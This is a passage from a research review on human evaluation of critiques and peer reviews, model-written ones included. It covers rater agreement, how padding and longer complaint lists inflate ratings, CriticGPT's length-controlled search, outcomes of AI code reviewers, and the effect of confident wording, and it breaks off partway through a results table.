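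Yes-or-no questions have the same problem. Kim and colleagues told scientists to mark a complaint "Not Correct" if they had even a slight doubt about it. Two scientists can share the same small doubt about a complaint and still give opposite verdicts, because one thinks the doubt is too small to count.

Raters can also disagree about what matters most, such as whether a review understands the paper or whether its advice is constructive. This may be why Goldberg and colleagues' best single rule for turning the four criterion scores into an overall score was off by about 0.45 points on average. The equivalent error for ratings of papers was 0.40, after adjusting for the longer scale. Fitting separate rules for authors, reviewers and the other groups did not improve the predictions, so authors don't seem to weigh the criteria noticeably differently from everyone else.

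Raters disagreed about as often on each criterion as on the overall score, so differences in how they weight the criteria can't fully explain the disagreement. They also disagree on the criteria themselves, such as whether a review shows an understanding of the paper or supports its claims.

Carelessness is harder to measure because the half of the variation in scores that the model leaves unexplained includes both careless mistakes and raters' considered opinions of particular reviews. To separate the two, researchers could ask the same people to rate the same reviews again some weeks later. Their opinions should mostly stay the same, but they would be unlikely to repeat the same careless mistakes.

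The best way to handle disagreement depends on its cause. Adding raters will average out carelessness, and having the same people rate everything removes the effect of differences in leniency. But if half the raters want thorough critiques and half want brief ones, averaging gives a score that neither half would agree with.

Practice can remove a lot of disagreement. In *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), annotators rated critiques of behavioural experiments, some written by people and some by a system that uses simulated participants. Agreement was still low after two rounds of rating. Between the third and fourth rounds, weighted kappa rose from 0.48 to 0.77 for critiques that reported structural errors, and from 0.71 to 0.85 for critiques that pointed out missed opportunities. Much of the early disagreement was therefore probably about how to use the scale. However, practice might also teach everyone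 the same mistaken reading of the scale, and agreement would be just as high. After the fourth round, each annotator rated different critiques, so the study could not check whether they stayed in agreement.

Kim and colleagues' scientists had no training or calibration session, which may be one reason for their low kappas.

### Agreement on different questions

Other recent studies, two of them on model-written critiques, show which judgements people find hard to agree on. For *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three experts sorted 60 comments from automated code reviewers into real bugs, valid suggestions and noise. For *TADDLE* (2026), two annotators scored 90 model-written peer reviews from 1 to 5.

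The other papers used human-written peer reviews. *ReviewScore* (2025) is about whether a point in a review is misinformed, for example because it gets a fact about the paper wrong or asks a question the paper already answers. For *CLAIMCHECK* (2025), AI researchers said how far they agreed with weaknesses that reviewers raised. For *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026), experts in language technology re-rated 30 reviews using the guidelines from an earlier study.

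| Study | Critiques | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CR-Bench-v2* | model-written | bug, valid suggestion or noise | 48% to 75%, depending on the pair |
| *TADDLE* | model-written | overall quality | weighted kappa 0.73 or 0.56 |
| Kim and colleagues | model-written | correct | 87.6%, kappa 0.47 |
| Kim and colleagues | model-written | significance, three levels | 59.3%, kappa 0.22 |
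| Kim and colleagues | model-written | sufficient evidence | 94.3%, kappa 0.29 |
| Kim and colleagues | human-written | significance, three levels | 60.2%, kappa 0.34 |
| *ReviewScore* | human-written | misinformed | alpha 0.49 |
| *CLAIMCHECK* | human-written | agrees with the weakness | alpha 0.18 |
| *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* | human-written | overall quality | alpha 0.46 |

The figures aren't directly comparable because the coefficients and the critiques differ. The two values for *TADDLE* come from the same 90 pairs of scores. The higher one uses quadratic weights, which count a two-point difference as four times as bad as a one-point difference, and the lower one uses linear weights, which count it as twice as bad. The annotators were within one point on 96.7% of the reviews and never more than two points apart, so quadratic weights make their agreement look better. Dividing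 the scale into low scores (1 to 3) and high scores (4 and 5) gives 84.4% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.64.

People find it harder to agree on how much a flaw matters than on whether it exists. When both scientists in Kim and colleagues' study accepted a model-written complaint, they rated its significance differently about 41% of the time. Any score that gives more weight to important complaints therefore depends heavily on who rated them.

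Raters can also find it hard to agree on whether a critique is correct. In *CLAIMCHECK*, raters often agreed on the type of complaint, with an alpha of 0.78 for complaints about novelty and 0.52 for complaints about related work. They agreed much less on whether the complaint was right. In *ReviewScore*, agreement was highest for reviewers' questions and lowest for their factual claims, perhaps because it is easier to tell whether a paper answers a question than whether a technical claim about it is true.

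Even experts found the code comments in *CR-Bench-v2* hard to label. When a language model was added as a fourth annotator, one annotator disagreed with the other three on 63% of the comments. The labels allow for such disagreement, since a comment about an error that users will rarely trigger could reasonably be labeled a bug or a valid suggestion.

Clearer definitions seem to improve agreement. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* reports that experts reached an average alpha of only 0.18 across the 12 aspects of quality in the original guidelines. The researchers then wrote new guidelines with six aspects. Three of these, which cover how substantial, actionable and well grounded a review is, had an average alpha of 0.55. For the other three, they report an agreement of 0.97, but on a different measure, so the higher figure doesn't show a bigger improvement.

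### Editors at medical journals

Some older studies found much better agreement. In *Evaluating peer reviews* (Feurer, Becker and colleagues, 1994), three graders scored human-written reviews using a form and a scoring guide. The intraclass correlation was 0.84, compared with 0.34 for a single rating in the NeurIPS data.

The form explains much of this agreement. Half of its 14 points were for timeliness, the grade sheet, etiquette and citations, and only two were for insight. Graders can score most of the items in that first half without deciding whether the reviewer's criticisms are right, and they can easily agree on whether a review was late. A total over seven items is also steadier than a single overall score, because errors on separate items partly cancel.

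Small teams can also settle their differences as they go, which the thousands of volunteers at NeurIPS could not do. For *Are reviewers suggested by authors as good as those chosen by editors?*, two people rated pairs of reviews from medical journals. After the first 20 pairs, they compared scores and resolved their major disagreements about how to interpret the form.

Reliability also depends on how much the reviews differ in quality. If a sample includes both excellent reviews and two-line dismissals, raters can tell them apart even if their scores are noisy. If the variance in quality at NeurIPS had been four times as large, with the same leniency and noise, the reliability of one rating would have been 4 / (4 + 0.441 + 1.467), or 0.68. A high reliability from one journal may therefore not apply to critiques that are all fairly good.

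Other studies of editors found less agreement. *Development and Validation of a Scoring Rubric for Editorial Evaluation* calls the reliability in several of them modest and attributes experts' disagreements partly to differences in their experiences, values and priorities.

### Agreement and accuracy

When two raters disagree about whether a complaint is correct, one of them must be wrong, so disagreement sets a minimum error rate. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study disagreed on 42 of the 340 model-written complaints, so at least 42 of their 680 verdicts, or 6%, were wrong. The pair of *CR-Bench-v2* experts who agreed least gave different labels to 52% of the comments. If each comment has one right label, their average error rate was at least 26%.

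Agreement between raters does not limit how many of their ratings could be wrong. Both scientists accepted 273 of the model-written complaints, but the agreement figures don't rule out that some of these were false and fooled them both. Goldberg and colleagues point out that raters would also be very consistent if most of them lazily gave every review the middle score.

A shared bias can make ratings look more reliable. In the NeurIPS model, "quality" is whatever raises a review's score with raters in general, whether or not it makes the review better. Suppose that true quality has a variance of 1, and that all raters prefer long reviews, which adds 0.5 to the variance of "quality" in the model. The reliability of one rating then rises from 0.34 to 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.441 + 1.467), or 0.44, although the scores follow true quality less closely. This example is realistic, since Goldberg and colleagues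 found in a separate experiment that padding a review raised its scores.

In a 1998 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Callaham tested editors' ratings of human-written reviews by comparing them with how many flaws the reviewers found in a fictitious manuscript. Editors had rated 4,161 reviews on a scale from 1 to 5, and 124 of the reviewers also reviewed the fictitious manuscript. Reviewers with higher average ratings reported more of its flaws, with a correlation of 0.53, and the highly rated reviewers reported twice as many as the poorly rated ones. Editors' ratings therefore help predict who finds flaws, but they leave about 72% of the variation in the number of flaws reported unexplained. The comparison also counted only real flaws, so a reviewer who reported many of them along with several imaginary ones would still have done well.

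## How length changes the rating

Raters tend to prefer longer critiques, but longer critiques often make more points. To separate the effect of length from that of content, Goldberg and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on human-written reviews at NeurIPS 2022. They wrote longer versions of ten reviews without adding new points and checked whether these scored higher than the originals.

### Padding ten reviews

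The originals were roughly 200 to 300 words long (mean 268), and the padded versions were roughly 600 to 850 (mean 755).

The researchers padded the reviews by hand. They opened each section with a sentence stating its purpose, repeated the summary under strengths and weaknesses, wrote out the reviewer's multiple-choice ratings as sentences, and copied in the paper's abstract. One original complaint starts "Training efficiency" and then explains that the method may be slow on large datasets. The padded version starts, "The second con in my opinion is regarding the training efficiency," and gives a nearly identical explanation.

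The 458 raters had all reviewed or overseen other papers at the conference, and none had seen these reviews before. Each rated either the original or the padded version of one review, assigned at random. The researchers didn't tell them the experiment was about length.

The researchers paired every rating of a padded review with every rating of its original. Their statistic, *tau*, is the share of pairs in which the padded version scores higher, with each tie counting as half. A tau of 0.5 means padding makes no difference. Suppose two raters give the padded version a 5 and a 3, and two others give the original a 4 and a 3. The padded version's 5 is higher than both of the original's scores, while its 3 is lower than the 4 and ties with the other 3. Tau is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0.5) / 4, or 0.625.

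Padded reviews scored 4.29 on average on the seven-point scale, compared with 3.73 for the originals. The measured effect was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.60 to 0.69. It was about as large for experienced meta-reviewers (0.61), who oversee the reviewing of several papers, as for ordinary reviewers (0.65).

If a tau of 0.64 looks small, that is mostly because single ratings are so noisy. Under Goldberg and colleagues' model of scores, two people who rate the same review typically differ by a point or more. If padding added 0.56 points to every score, the padded version would win about 65% of pairs of single ratings. Collecting more ratings would make it win more often, about 86% of the time with the average of eight ratings for each version. Under the same model, 0.56 points would lift a middling review above roughly three quarters of the others.

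### Why coverage rose most

Padding also significantly raised the scores on all four criteria, which run from −2 to 2.

| Criterion | Tau | Increase in mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Covers all the required aspects | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Gives constructive feedback | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Supports its evaluations | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Shows an understanding of the paper | 0.57 | 0.25 |

The form helps explain the result for coverage, since reviewers are supposed to comment on soundness, presentation and contribution. One reviewer rated all three "good" in the multiple-choice boxes but wrote nothing about presentation. The padded version of that review adds a sentence saying that all three are good. A rater who looks for a comment on presentation will now find one, although it only repeats the multiple-choice rating.

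Coverage is also easy to judge by skimming, but a rater has to compare a complaint with the paper to decide whether it is well supported. Repeating the complaint doesn't change the result of that comparison. Copying the abstract might have made the reviewer seem to understand the paper better, but the raters had the paper in front of them and may have recognised the text.

Besides adding length, padding phrases like "in my opinion" make a review sound gentler, and the form counts politeness as part of being constructive. One original put its only strength and its main weakness in the same sentence. The padded version separates them and introduces each clearly, which some readers might find easier to follow. But a padded review takes nearly three times as long to read, so a fair rater might have scored it lower than the original.

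The confidence interval covers variation between raters but not between reviews, so a different set of ten reviews could give a result outside it. The raters were volunteers who had not reviewed these papers, and Goldberg and colleagues point out that people who know a paper better might respond differently to padding.

### What correlations can't show

Most other evidence on length is correlational. At CVPR 2012, a computer vision conference, authors tended to rate longer reviews of their papers as slightly more helpful. They may have been rewarding care rather than length, because a careful reviewer notices more and therefore writes more. In the NeurIPS experiment, the padded and original versions came from the same reviewers and made the same points, so differences in care can't explain the result.

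Maddi and Miotti (2023), in *On the peer review reports*, studied citations instead of ratings. They ran nine regressions on about 37,000 human-written reports of 200 to 3,000 words, adjusting for things like the journal's impact factor, the paper's funding and its field. Papers with longer reports had more citations in eight of the nine, although two of those results were significant only at the lenient 10% level. The link was also fairly weak. In the regressions on raw citation counts that used all these reports, a report twice as long went with about 3% or 8% more citations, depending on the statistical model.

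Maddi and Miotti suggest that reviewers who write long reports ask for more changes, and that these changes improve the paper. But an ambitious paper might attract both longer reports and more citations. The sample also includes only published papers and reports that reviewers chose to record on Publons, a website where they get credit for reviewing.

Longer model-written feedback can even be correlated with worse results. *It's Complicated* (2026) examined feedback that a language model gave students on their programs. When the feedback was about 205 characters longer, the odds that the student's next submission was correct were roughly half as high. Long feedback may have overwhelmed the students, or programs with more errors may have received longer feedback and also been harder to fix.

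Length may also help explain why model-written feedback does so well against feedback from teachers. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) notes that in several studies where models did better, the examples of human feedback were much shorter, and suggests that this accounts for much of the difference. In the paper's own comparison, which used a detailed scoring rubric, the teaching assistant who wrote the most scored below the model, while a fairly concise one scored close to the top. The rubric may have limited the effect of length, but the comparison included too few teaching assistants to be sure.

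### Does padding help model-written critiques?

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary the length of a model-written critique while keeping its content fixed. The best available evidence is therefore the NeurIPS result, which has to be extrapolated from human-written reviews.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports the closest experiment on model-written text. Participants saw a model's answers to questions, with explanations of different lengths. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The longer explanations also contained more information, so length alone may not explain the added confidence. The result also may not apply to critiques, because the explanations supported an answer rather than criticizing it.

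*JudgmentBench* (2026) originally used pairs of model-written answers in which the better answer was almost always the longer one. To reverse the lengths, the researchers had a model rewrite weaker answers to be longer than the better ones, then asked the same people to judge the pairs again. They concede that this can't separate a preference for length from a judgement of quality, because a model that writes more may also add useful analysis. The NeurIPS researchers avoided this problem by writing the padding themselves.

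If raters do reward padding, the size of the effect will depend partly on how much longer the model-written critiques are. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, reviews classified as fully AI-generated averaged 507 words, compared with 424 for reviews that people wrote alone or with AI help. That gap of about 20% is far smaller than the one in the padding experiment. But the length of a model's review depends heavily on its instructions. The researchers' own reviewing agent averaged 1,341 words per review because they had asked for a detailed format.

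The gap seems larger in the training data for CriticGPT. In one part of the data, model-written critiques averaged 310 tokens (words or pieces of words) and human-written ones averaged 126. However, the human texts probably weren't full reviews. The published totals imply about three model-written critiques and one human-written critique for each question, which matches a procedure McAleese and colleagues describe, in which a person inserted a bug, described it, and then ranked that description against three model-written critiques. Describing a bug you have just inserted takes fewer words than reviewing a whole program.

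People wrote shorter reviews when they had to look for bugs themselves. But they reportedly also made fewer comments, so at least part of the difference in length comes from the number of comments and not from padding.

CriticGPT pads its critiques a little. All three of its critiques printed in the paper end with a general remark, such as "These issues must be addressed for a more secure and robust implementation." These remarks add no complaint and give the programmer nothing to check.

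It's hard to say whether remarks like this raise CriticGPT's ratings. OpenAI told its raters to favour concise critiques and had them compare critiques side by side. Unlike the NeurIPS raters, they could tell when a short critique made the same points as a long one. Side-by-side comparison probably reduces the advantage of padding, and might reverse it.

Ratings of model-written peer reviews are probably more vulnerable to length bias. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* reports that respondents to the AAAI-26 survey, who scored each kind of review on fixed scales, rated the model-written reviews as more thorough than the human ones, for accepted and rejected papers alike. Thoroughness is close to coverage, the criterion that padding raised most at NeurIPS. The model-written reviews may have been more thorough, but the ratings alone can't show it. In an earlier study, authors rated GPT-4's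 reviews as more helpful than some human-written ones. Goldberg and colleagues warn that length bias could have produced that result if GPT-4 was adding filler.

### When extra words are worth reading

Extra words make a complaint quicker to check when they explain the flaw, locate it or give evidence for it, as a quotation from the story would for the Minecraft critique. Some models use their extra words this way more than others, so two reviews of the same length can differ a lot in how easy they are to check. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that a GPT model referred to specific figures, tables, sections and equations much more often than human reviewers did, while a Llama model rarely pointed to any particular place in the paper.

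People can also write very long reviews that are worth the time. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* scored thousands of reviews automatically, and the top one ran to ten pages. Length counted towards the score, so the ranking proves little, but the reviewed paper's authors were impressed enough to offer the reviewer co-authorship. The researchers still warn that padding can inflate a score based on length, just as it fools people.

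An experiment could separate useful length from padding by presenting each complaint in three versions: a short one, a padded one that repeats the same point in more words, and one as long as the padded version that uses the extra space to give the flaw's location and the evidence for it. Each rater would see one version of each complaint, score its helpfulness and say whether it was correct. The researchers would need to know beforehand which complaints were correct, for example by planting some of the flaws.

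If raters scored the padded version higher than the short one but were no better at judging which complaints were correct, they would be rewarding length itself. If only the version with evidence scored higher, and raters also made fewer mistakes about which complaints were correct, the higher score would be justified.

The experiment should include false complaints too. Adding a relevant quotation from the paper should lower a false complaint's helpfulness score, because raters can more easily reject the complaint when they see that the passage doesn't support it. If the score rises instead, raters are responding to the presence of a quotation rather than its content.

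## The number of complaints and their severity

Adding complaints to a critique, unlike padding it with extra words, makes it more likely to mention the flaw that matters. Its ratings can therefore rise even if the critic is no better at telling real flaws from imaginary ones.

### Why a longer list looks better

Suppose an answer has one reference flaw, and each complaint independently has a 15% chance of describing that flaw and a 10% chance of being false. Otherwise, the complaint is true but about something else. A critique with n complaints then mentions the reference flaw with probability 1 − 0.85^n and contains at least one false complaint with probability 1 − 0.9^n.

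| Complaints | Mentions the reference flaw | Contains a false complaint | Average number of false complaints | Share of complaints that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 19% | 0.2 | 10% |
| 4 | 48% | 34% | 0.4 | 10% |
| 8 | 73% | 57% | 0.8 | 10% |
| 16 | 93% | 81% | 1.6 | 10% |

The critic is equally accurate in every row, but it looks more than twice as good at finding the flaw when it makes eight complaints as when it makes two.

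The longer critique may also look less accurate, depending on what raters are asked. If they are asked whether a critique contains any false complaint, as on the OpenAI form, the answer is yes three times as often for the critique with eight complaints. If they are asked what share of the complaints is false, the answer is 10% for both critiques. The time a reader wastes depends on the average number of false complaints, which is four times as high for the longer critique.

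These figures assume that the complaints are independent, meaning that whether one is right doesn't affect the odds that the next is. But a critic that misreads a program may make several false complaints as a result. It may also make eight complaints that express only two ideas, which leaves its chance of mentioning the reference flaw at 28%. Even if the complaints are independent, each one adds less to the chance of catching the flaw than the one before. The eighth adds about 5 points, compared with 15 for the first, but takes just as long to check.

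Counting complaints also ignores their severity. On Saunders and colleagues' doubling scale, a minor complaint has a weight of 1 and a critical one has a weight of 8, so one critical complaint outweighs five minor ones but not nine. Subtracting points for the time readers spend checking each complaint helps more. If each complaint loses one point, minor complaints add nothing to the total, however many there are, while the critical one still adds 7.

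### Making a critic write longer lists

McAleese and colleagues found that model-written critiques of code were more likely to catch a given bug when they made more claims, but longer critiques were also more likely to contain nitpicks and false complaints. Models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones.

The researchers then built a search procedure, *Force Sampling Beam Search*, that controls how many complaints CriticGPT makes. CriticGPT normally quotes a piece of the code, which the researchers call a highlight, and then comments on it. The search forces it to keep adding highlights:

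1. The program inserts the marker that opens a quotation, so the model has to quote some part of the code and criticise it. The model writes four versions.
2. The reward model scores each version, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program deletes the marker that ends each of these critiques, along with any final paragraph that quotes no code. It then opens a new quotation, and the model writes four continuations of each critique.
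4. The program repeats the scoring and continuation until there have been four rounds. The first round produces 4 candidates and each later round produces 8, for a total of 28.
5. From all 28, the program picks the critique with the highest value of

reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlights

The length modifier is a bonus added to the reward-model score for each highlight. In an invented example, one candidate critique has two highlights and a reward-model score of 1.0, and another has five highlights and a score of 0.4. With a modifier of 0.1, the shorter critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. With a modifier of 0.3, the longer one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. The extra complaints lower the predicted rating, but a large enough bonus outweighs this.

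McAleese and colleagues tried four values of the modifier, which gave CriticGPT an average of two, three, four or five highlights. For each value, they plotted how often CriticGPT's critiques were comprehensive against how often they contained nitpicks or false complaints. The points form a curve along which critiques miss fewer problems but make more spurious complaints. Developers can choose a point on it by changing the modifier, without retraining the model.

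A better critic makes fewer spurious complaints for the same comprehensiveness. Comparing two critics at a single setting can therefore be misleading, because one may seem more comprehensive only because it writes longer lists. When the researchers applied the same search to ChatGPT, which had no special training in critique, its critiques became more comprehensive but never reached high precision. People who edited CriticGPT's drafts removed many of its comments, and the edited critiques had fewer spurious complaints than equally comprehensive critiques from the model alone.

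The version that McAleese and colleagues usually call CriticGPT averages four highlights, but they say they don't know which setting would help raters most. To find out, they would have to collect a separate set of training data with each setting and compare the resulting models, which they considered too expensive.

### Is the preference for CriticGPT a bias?

On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones in 62.8% of comparisons (69% confidence interval: 60.5% to 65.1%), even though the human critiques had far fewer nitpicks and false complaints. The raters may have reasonably accepted the extra complaints because CriticGPT found more bugs, or they may have given false complaints too little weight.

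There is a good case that the models' additional complaints were worth including, because the critiques are meant to help people check training data, where a missed bug can teach a model to write bad code. McAleese and colleagues think the human reviewers missed more of the inserted bugs mainly because they made fewer comments, even though they spent a median of about fifty minutes on each program.

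Whether a longer list of complaints is worth the extra time depends on how valuable it is to catch a flaw. Under the invented figures in the two-critique example, checking a complaint takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. Going from two complaints to eight adds 30 minutes of checking and an average of 12 minutes lost to false alarms, but raises the chance of catching the reference flaw by 45 points. If the other complaints have no value, the longer list saves time overall if catching the flaw saves more than about 93 minutes. Most of the extra time goes to checking, so a list can be too long even if every complaint on it is true.

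The raters didn't have to repair the code, though, so a false alarm never led them to rewrite something that worked. They could also see a description of the known bug, so crediting a critique for catching it took less work than spotting a false complaint.

In another comparison on the same kind of code, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time. OpenAI attributes this partly to CriticGPT making fewer nitpicks and false complaints. But CriticGPT's critiques were also more comprehensive, so the result doesn't show how much raters cared about accuracy.

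Without the search, CriticGPT, which was trained on the ratings, was more cautious than ChatGPT and could be less comprehensive on naturally occurring bugs. McAleese and colleagues think its caution and its smaller training budget both contributed to its being less comprehensive. If raters had rewarded the number of complaints above all, training should have made it less cautious and more comprehensive.

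The critiques people wrote by editing CriticGPT's drafts are harder to reconcile with the favourable reading. They were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own critiques and contained fewer nitpicks and false complaints, so raters should have preferred them to unaided human critiques more often. But raters did so only 60.4% of the time, compared with 62.8% for CriticGPT alone. The difference is within the margin of error, and editing may have removed other things that raters liked. Still, there is no sign that the extra accuracy raised the ratings, which suggests that raters gave it too little weight.

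### The extra complaints are mostly minor

In Saunders and colleagues' experiment on summaries, people who saw eight model-written critiques listed about 50% more flaws than people working alone. The largest increase was in minor flaws, but people who saw critiques also listed more major and critical ones.

People also gave the summaries lower ratings when they had the model's critiques. For model-written summaries, people working alone found something to criticise 54% of the time and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With the critiques, those figures were 78% and 4.9. Some of that drop is probably justified, since people found more serious flaws with the critiques, but many small complaints may also have made decent summaries look worse than they were. The researchers acknowledge that some of the complaints people found with assistance were unimportant or nit-picky.

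The experiment also shows that the number of invalid complaints can rise while their share hardly changes. The people who had written the deliberately misleading summaries judged whether each complaint about them was valid. They accepted 73% of the complaints from readers without assistance and 71% of those from readers with it. But the number of valid complaints per summary rose from 0.62 without assistance to 0.96 with it. These figures imply that the number of invalid complaints per summary rose from about 0.23 to 0.39, or by roughly 70%.

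Sorting the critiques by their predicted chance of being called helpful may have favoured minor complaints, because that chance doesn't depend directly on how much the flaw matters. A rater can confirm a spelling correction at a glance, so it might have a 95% chance of being called helpful. A complaint that the summary gets the plot backwards might have only a 70% chance, because some raters won't follow the argument, so it would rank below the spelling correction. If the two flaws have severity weights of 1 and 8, multiplying each probability by its weight gives 0.95 and 5.6, which puts the plot complaint first. But this requires a reliable estimate of severity, and raters find it hard to agree on severity.

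### When people have to act on the complaints

Programmers' responses to automated code reviews are a useful check on the ratings from people paid to read critiques, because programmers have to decide whether each complaint is worth a change. The reviews appear on *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that others can inspect before accepting.

Lin, Liang and colleagues studied replies to CodeRabbit, a popular reviewing tool, in 239 public projects (*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, 2026). Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues looked at 54,713 comments from three coding tools (*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, 2026). *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) covers four simpler tools and the human reviewers on the same projects over the same period. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) describes one company's experience. OpenAI reports how often programmers change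 their code after a comment from its own reviewer.

| Study | Who wrote the comments | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cynthia and colleagues | Copilot | discussion marked as resolved | 72.9% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Cursor | discussion marked as resolved | 67.2% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Codex | discussion marked as resolved | 54.8% |
| *Automated Code Review In Practice* | a company's automated reviewer | comment resolved | 73.8% |
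| Trębacz and colleagues | OpenAI's reviewer | programmer changes the code | 52.7% |
| Lin and colleagues | CodeRabbit | programmer's reply accepts the comment | 36.4% |
| *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* | four simpler tools | later code addresses the comment | 0.9% to 19.2% |
| *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* | human reviewers | later code addresses the comment | 60.0% |

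Much of this variation comes from how the studies define success. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that applying a suggested edit, closing a discussion and fixing the flaw are different outcomes. Programmers can close a discussion without changing anything, or fix the flaw and leave the discussion open. Cynthia and colleagues found that programmers had accepted the comment in 114 of the 470 still-open discussions they read.

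The CodeRabbit figure covers only the 9% of comments that got a reply. The acceptance rate among all CodeRabbit comments could be higher, because a programmer who agrees can just fix the code, while one who disagrees may want to explain why. But programmers may also have ignored many of the comments they didn't answer.

The comparison with human reviewers is more informative, because both groups were judged by the same standard. The best of the four tools had a success rate less than a third of the human reviewers' rate. But these tools were fairly crude, and about 40% of the comments from the most widely used one contained no specific suggestion. Newer tools may do much better. CodeRabbit's acceptance rate rose by about half a percentage point a month between September 2023 and September 2025.

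### Why programmers reject comments

Programmers rejected 56.3% of the CodeRabbit comments they replied to. Lin and colleagues classified 43% of these rejected comments as false complaints and 42% as valid but unwanted. The rest were redundant or outside the scope of the change. The researchers used a language model for most of the classification, after checking it against their own labels.

In one case, CodeRabbit suggested replacing several tests of Portuguese holidays with a more compact loop. It correctly labelled the suggestion a nitpick and said the existing version was fine. The programmer replied that the existing version was readable.

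Other unwanted comments were about more substantial problems. CodeRabbit correctly flagged a new function for not handling errors, but the programmer was building a prototype and had left error handling out on purpose. A rater who had only the code would probably call that complaint correct and helpful. Cynthia and colleagues also found that programmers most often left comments unresolved because the code was deliberately written that way. This was the reason in 112 of the 470 discussions, compared with 67 in which the comment was wrong.

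More accurate critics won't necessarily solve this problem. As CodeRabbit improved, the share of its rejected comments that were invalid fell, and the share that were valid but unwanted rose. To avoid unwanted comments, a critic needs information about what the programmer is trying to do as well as what the code does.

Developers also spend time on useful comments. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid. At the company in *Automated Code Review In Practice*, programmers resolved nearly three quarters of the automated comments, but the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. Other changes at the company might explain some of the increase. One employee complained that every fix triggered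 another review and the later comments were often redundant.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) calculated the share of useful comments on each of 98 closed pull requests that only automated tools had reviewed. The pull requests where at least 80% of comments were useful mostly had one to three comments. This result is consistent with short reviews being better, but doesn't show that they are, because chance alone would produce the same pattern. If every comment had a 50% chance of being useful, half of all one-comment reviews would score 100%, while only about 4% of eight-comment reviews would reach 80%.

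### What action rates miss

Programmers' actions are also biased towards minor complaints. Cynthia and colleagues' counts imply that programmers acted on about 74% of comments about style, documentation and structure, compared with 67% of comments about whether the code works. The highest rate, 84%, was for a small group of comments that gave no explanation. Most of these were about documentation, formatting and names, which are easy to fix and hard to get wrong.

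Copilot had a higher resolution rate than Cursor or Codex, but only 18% of its resolved comments were about functional defects, meaning missing or broken features, compared with about 88% for the other two. A tool could raise its resolution rate by reporting more typos and fewer crashes. An action rate that ignores severity therefore has the same weakness as a yes-or-no helpfulness rating.

How easy a comment is to act on also matters. Programmers accepted 75.5% of comments that came with code they could apply directly, compared with 64.6% of the others. A ready-made fix makes a comment more useful by saving time, but it may also make a marginal complaint easier to accept than to argue about.

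### Why OpenAI chose shorter lists

Maja Trębacz, who devised the search that lengthens CriticGPT's critiques, later worked on the OpenAI reviewer for programmers, which is meant to limit them. In a talk about that reviewer, Trębacz described the number of issues it reports as the most basic way to trade recall against precision. If developers tell GPT-5 to list every possible problem, it finds more real ones but raises more false alarms. If they tell it to report only serious bugs that a programmer would surely fix, it reports fewer of both.

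Trębacz and colleagues set their reviewer closer to the second option so that programmers would keep using it. In a human evaluation, GPT-5, given only the changed lines and a standard prompt, found many important problems but raised many false alarms. A version trained for code review made comments that were less likely to be wrong or unimportant. Projects can also set their own balance through written instructions, since a team working on security may want to see doubtful complaints that would annoy someone writing a quick script.

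Over 80% of users' reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive, and programmers changed their code after about half of its comments. We can learn little from these figures about how much recall the team gave up, because users can't react to complaints the reviewer left out. If a reviewer made only one safe comment a month, programmers could act on every comment even though the reviewer missed nearly every bug.

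## Confident wording and harsh tone

The wording of a complaint can also affect its rating. A critic can sound more or less certain that a flaw exists, exaggerate how much it matters, or be rude about the work or its author. A complaint can have any one of these features without the others, though they are easily lumped together as "tone".

| Version | Complaint |
|---|---|
| Cautious | This may crash on an empty list, because it divides by the list's length. |
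| Certain | This crashes on an empty list, because it divides by the list's length. |
| Overstated | This may crash on an empty list, because it divides by the list's length. That makes the whole program unusable. |
| Harsh | This may crash on an empty list, because it divides by the list's length. Any beginner would have caught that. |

All four versions name the same flaw and give the same reason, so a rater would check the same line of code for each. The insult in the harsh version adds no information about the flaw, so if it raises the rating, that is a bias. The overstated version adds a claim about the program that is false unless the program often handles empty lists.

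Confident wording is harder to assess because it can be informative. Suppose a critic is right about 90% of the complaints it states confidently and 60% of those it hedges. If catching a real flaw saves 40 minutes, checking a complaint takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 20, a confident complaint saves an average of 29 minutes and a hedged one saves 11. Raters should prefer the confident complaints. But if they also prefer confident complaints from a critic that never hedges, whether it is right or wrong, they are rewarding only the wording.

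### Certainty and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether people miss more errors in confident text. Five models of the time wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, rather than critiques. Hidden instructions told the models to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", or gave no direction about tone. Other instructions varied the complexity of the language. The study covered 1,500 answers.

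One group of crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and another rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found an error, excluding refusals. An "inconsistency" is a statement that misrepresents the request, as when a summary changes a fact in the article.

| Instruction to the model | Factual error: crowdworkers | Factual error: researchers | Inconsistency: crowdworkers | Inconsistency: researchers |
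|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

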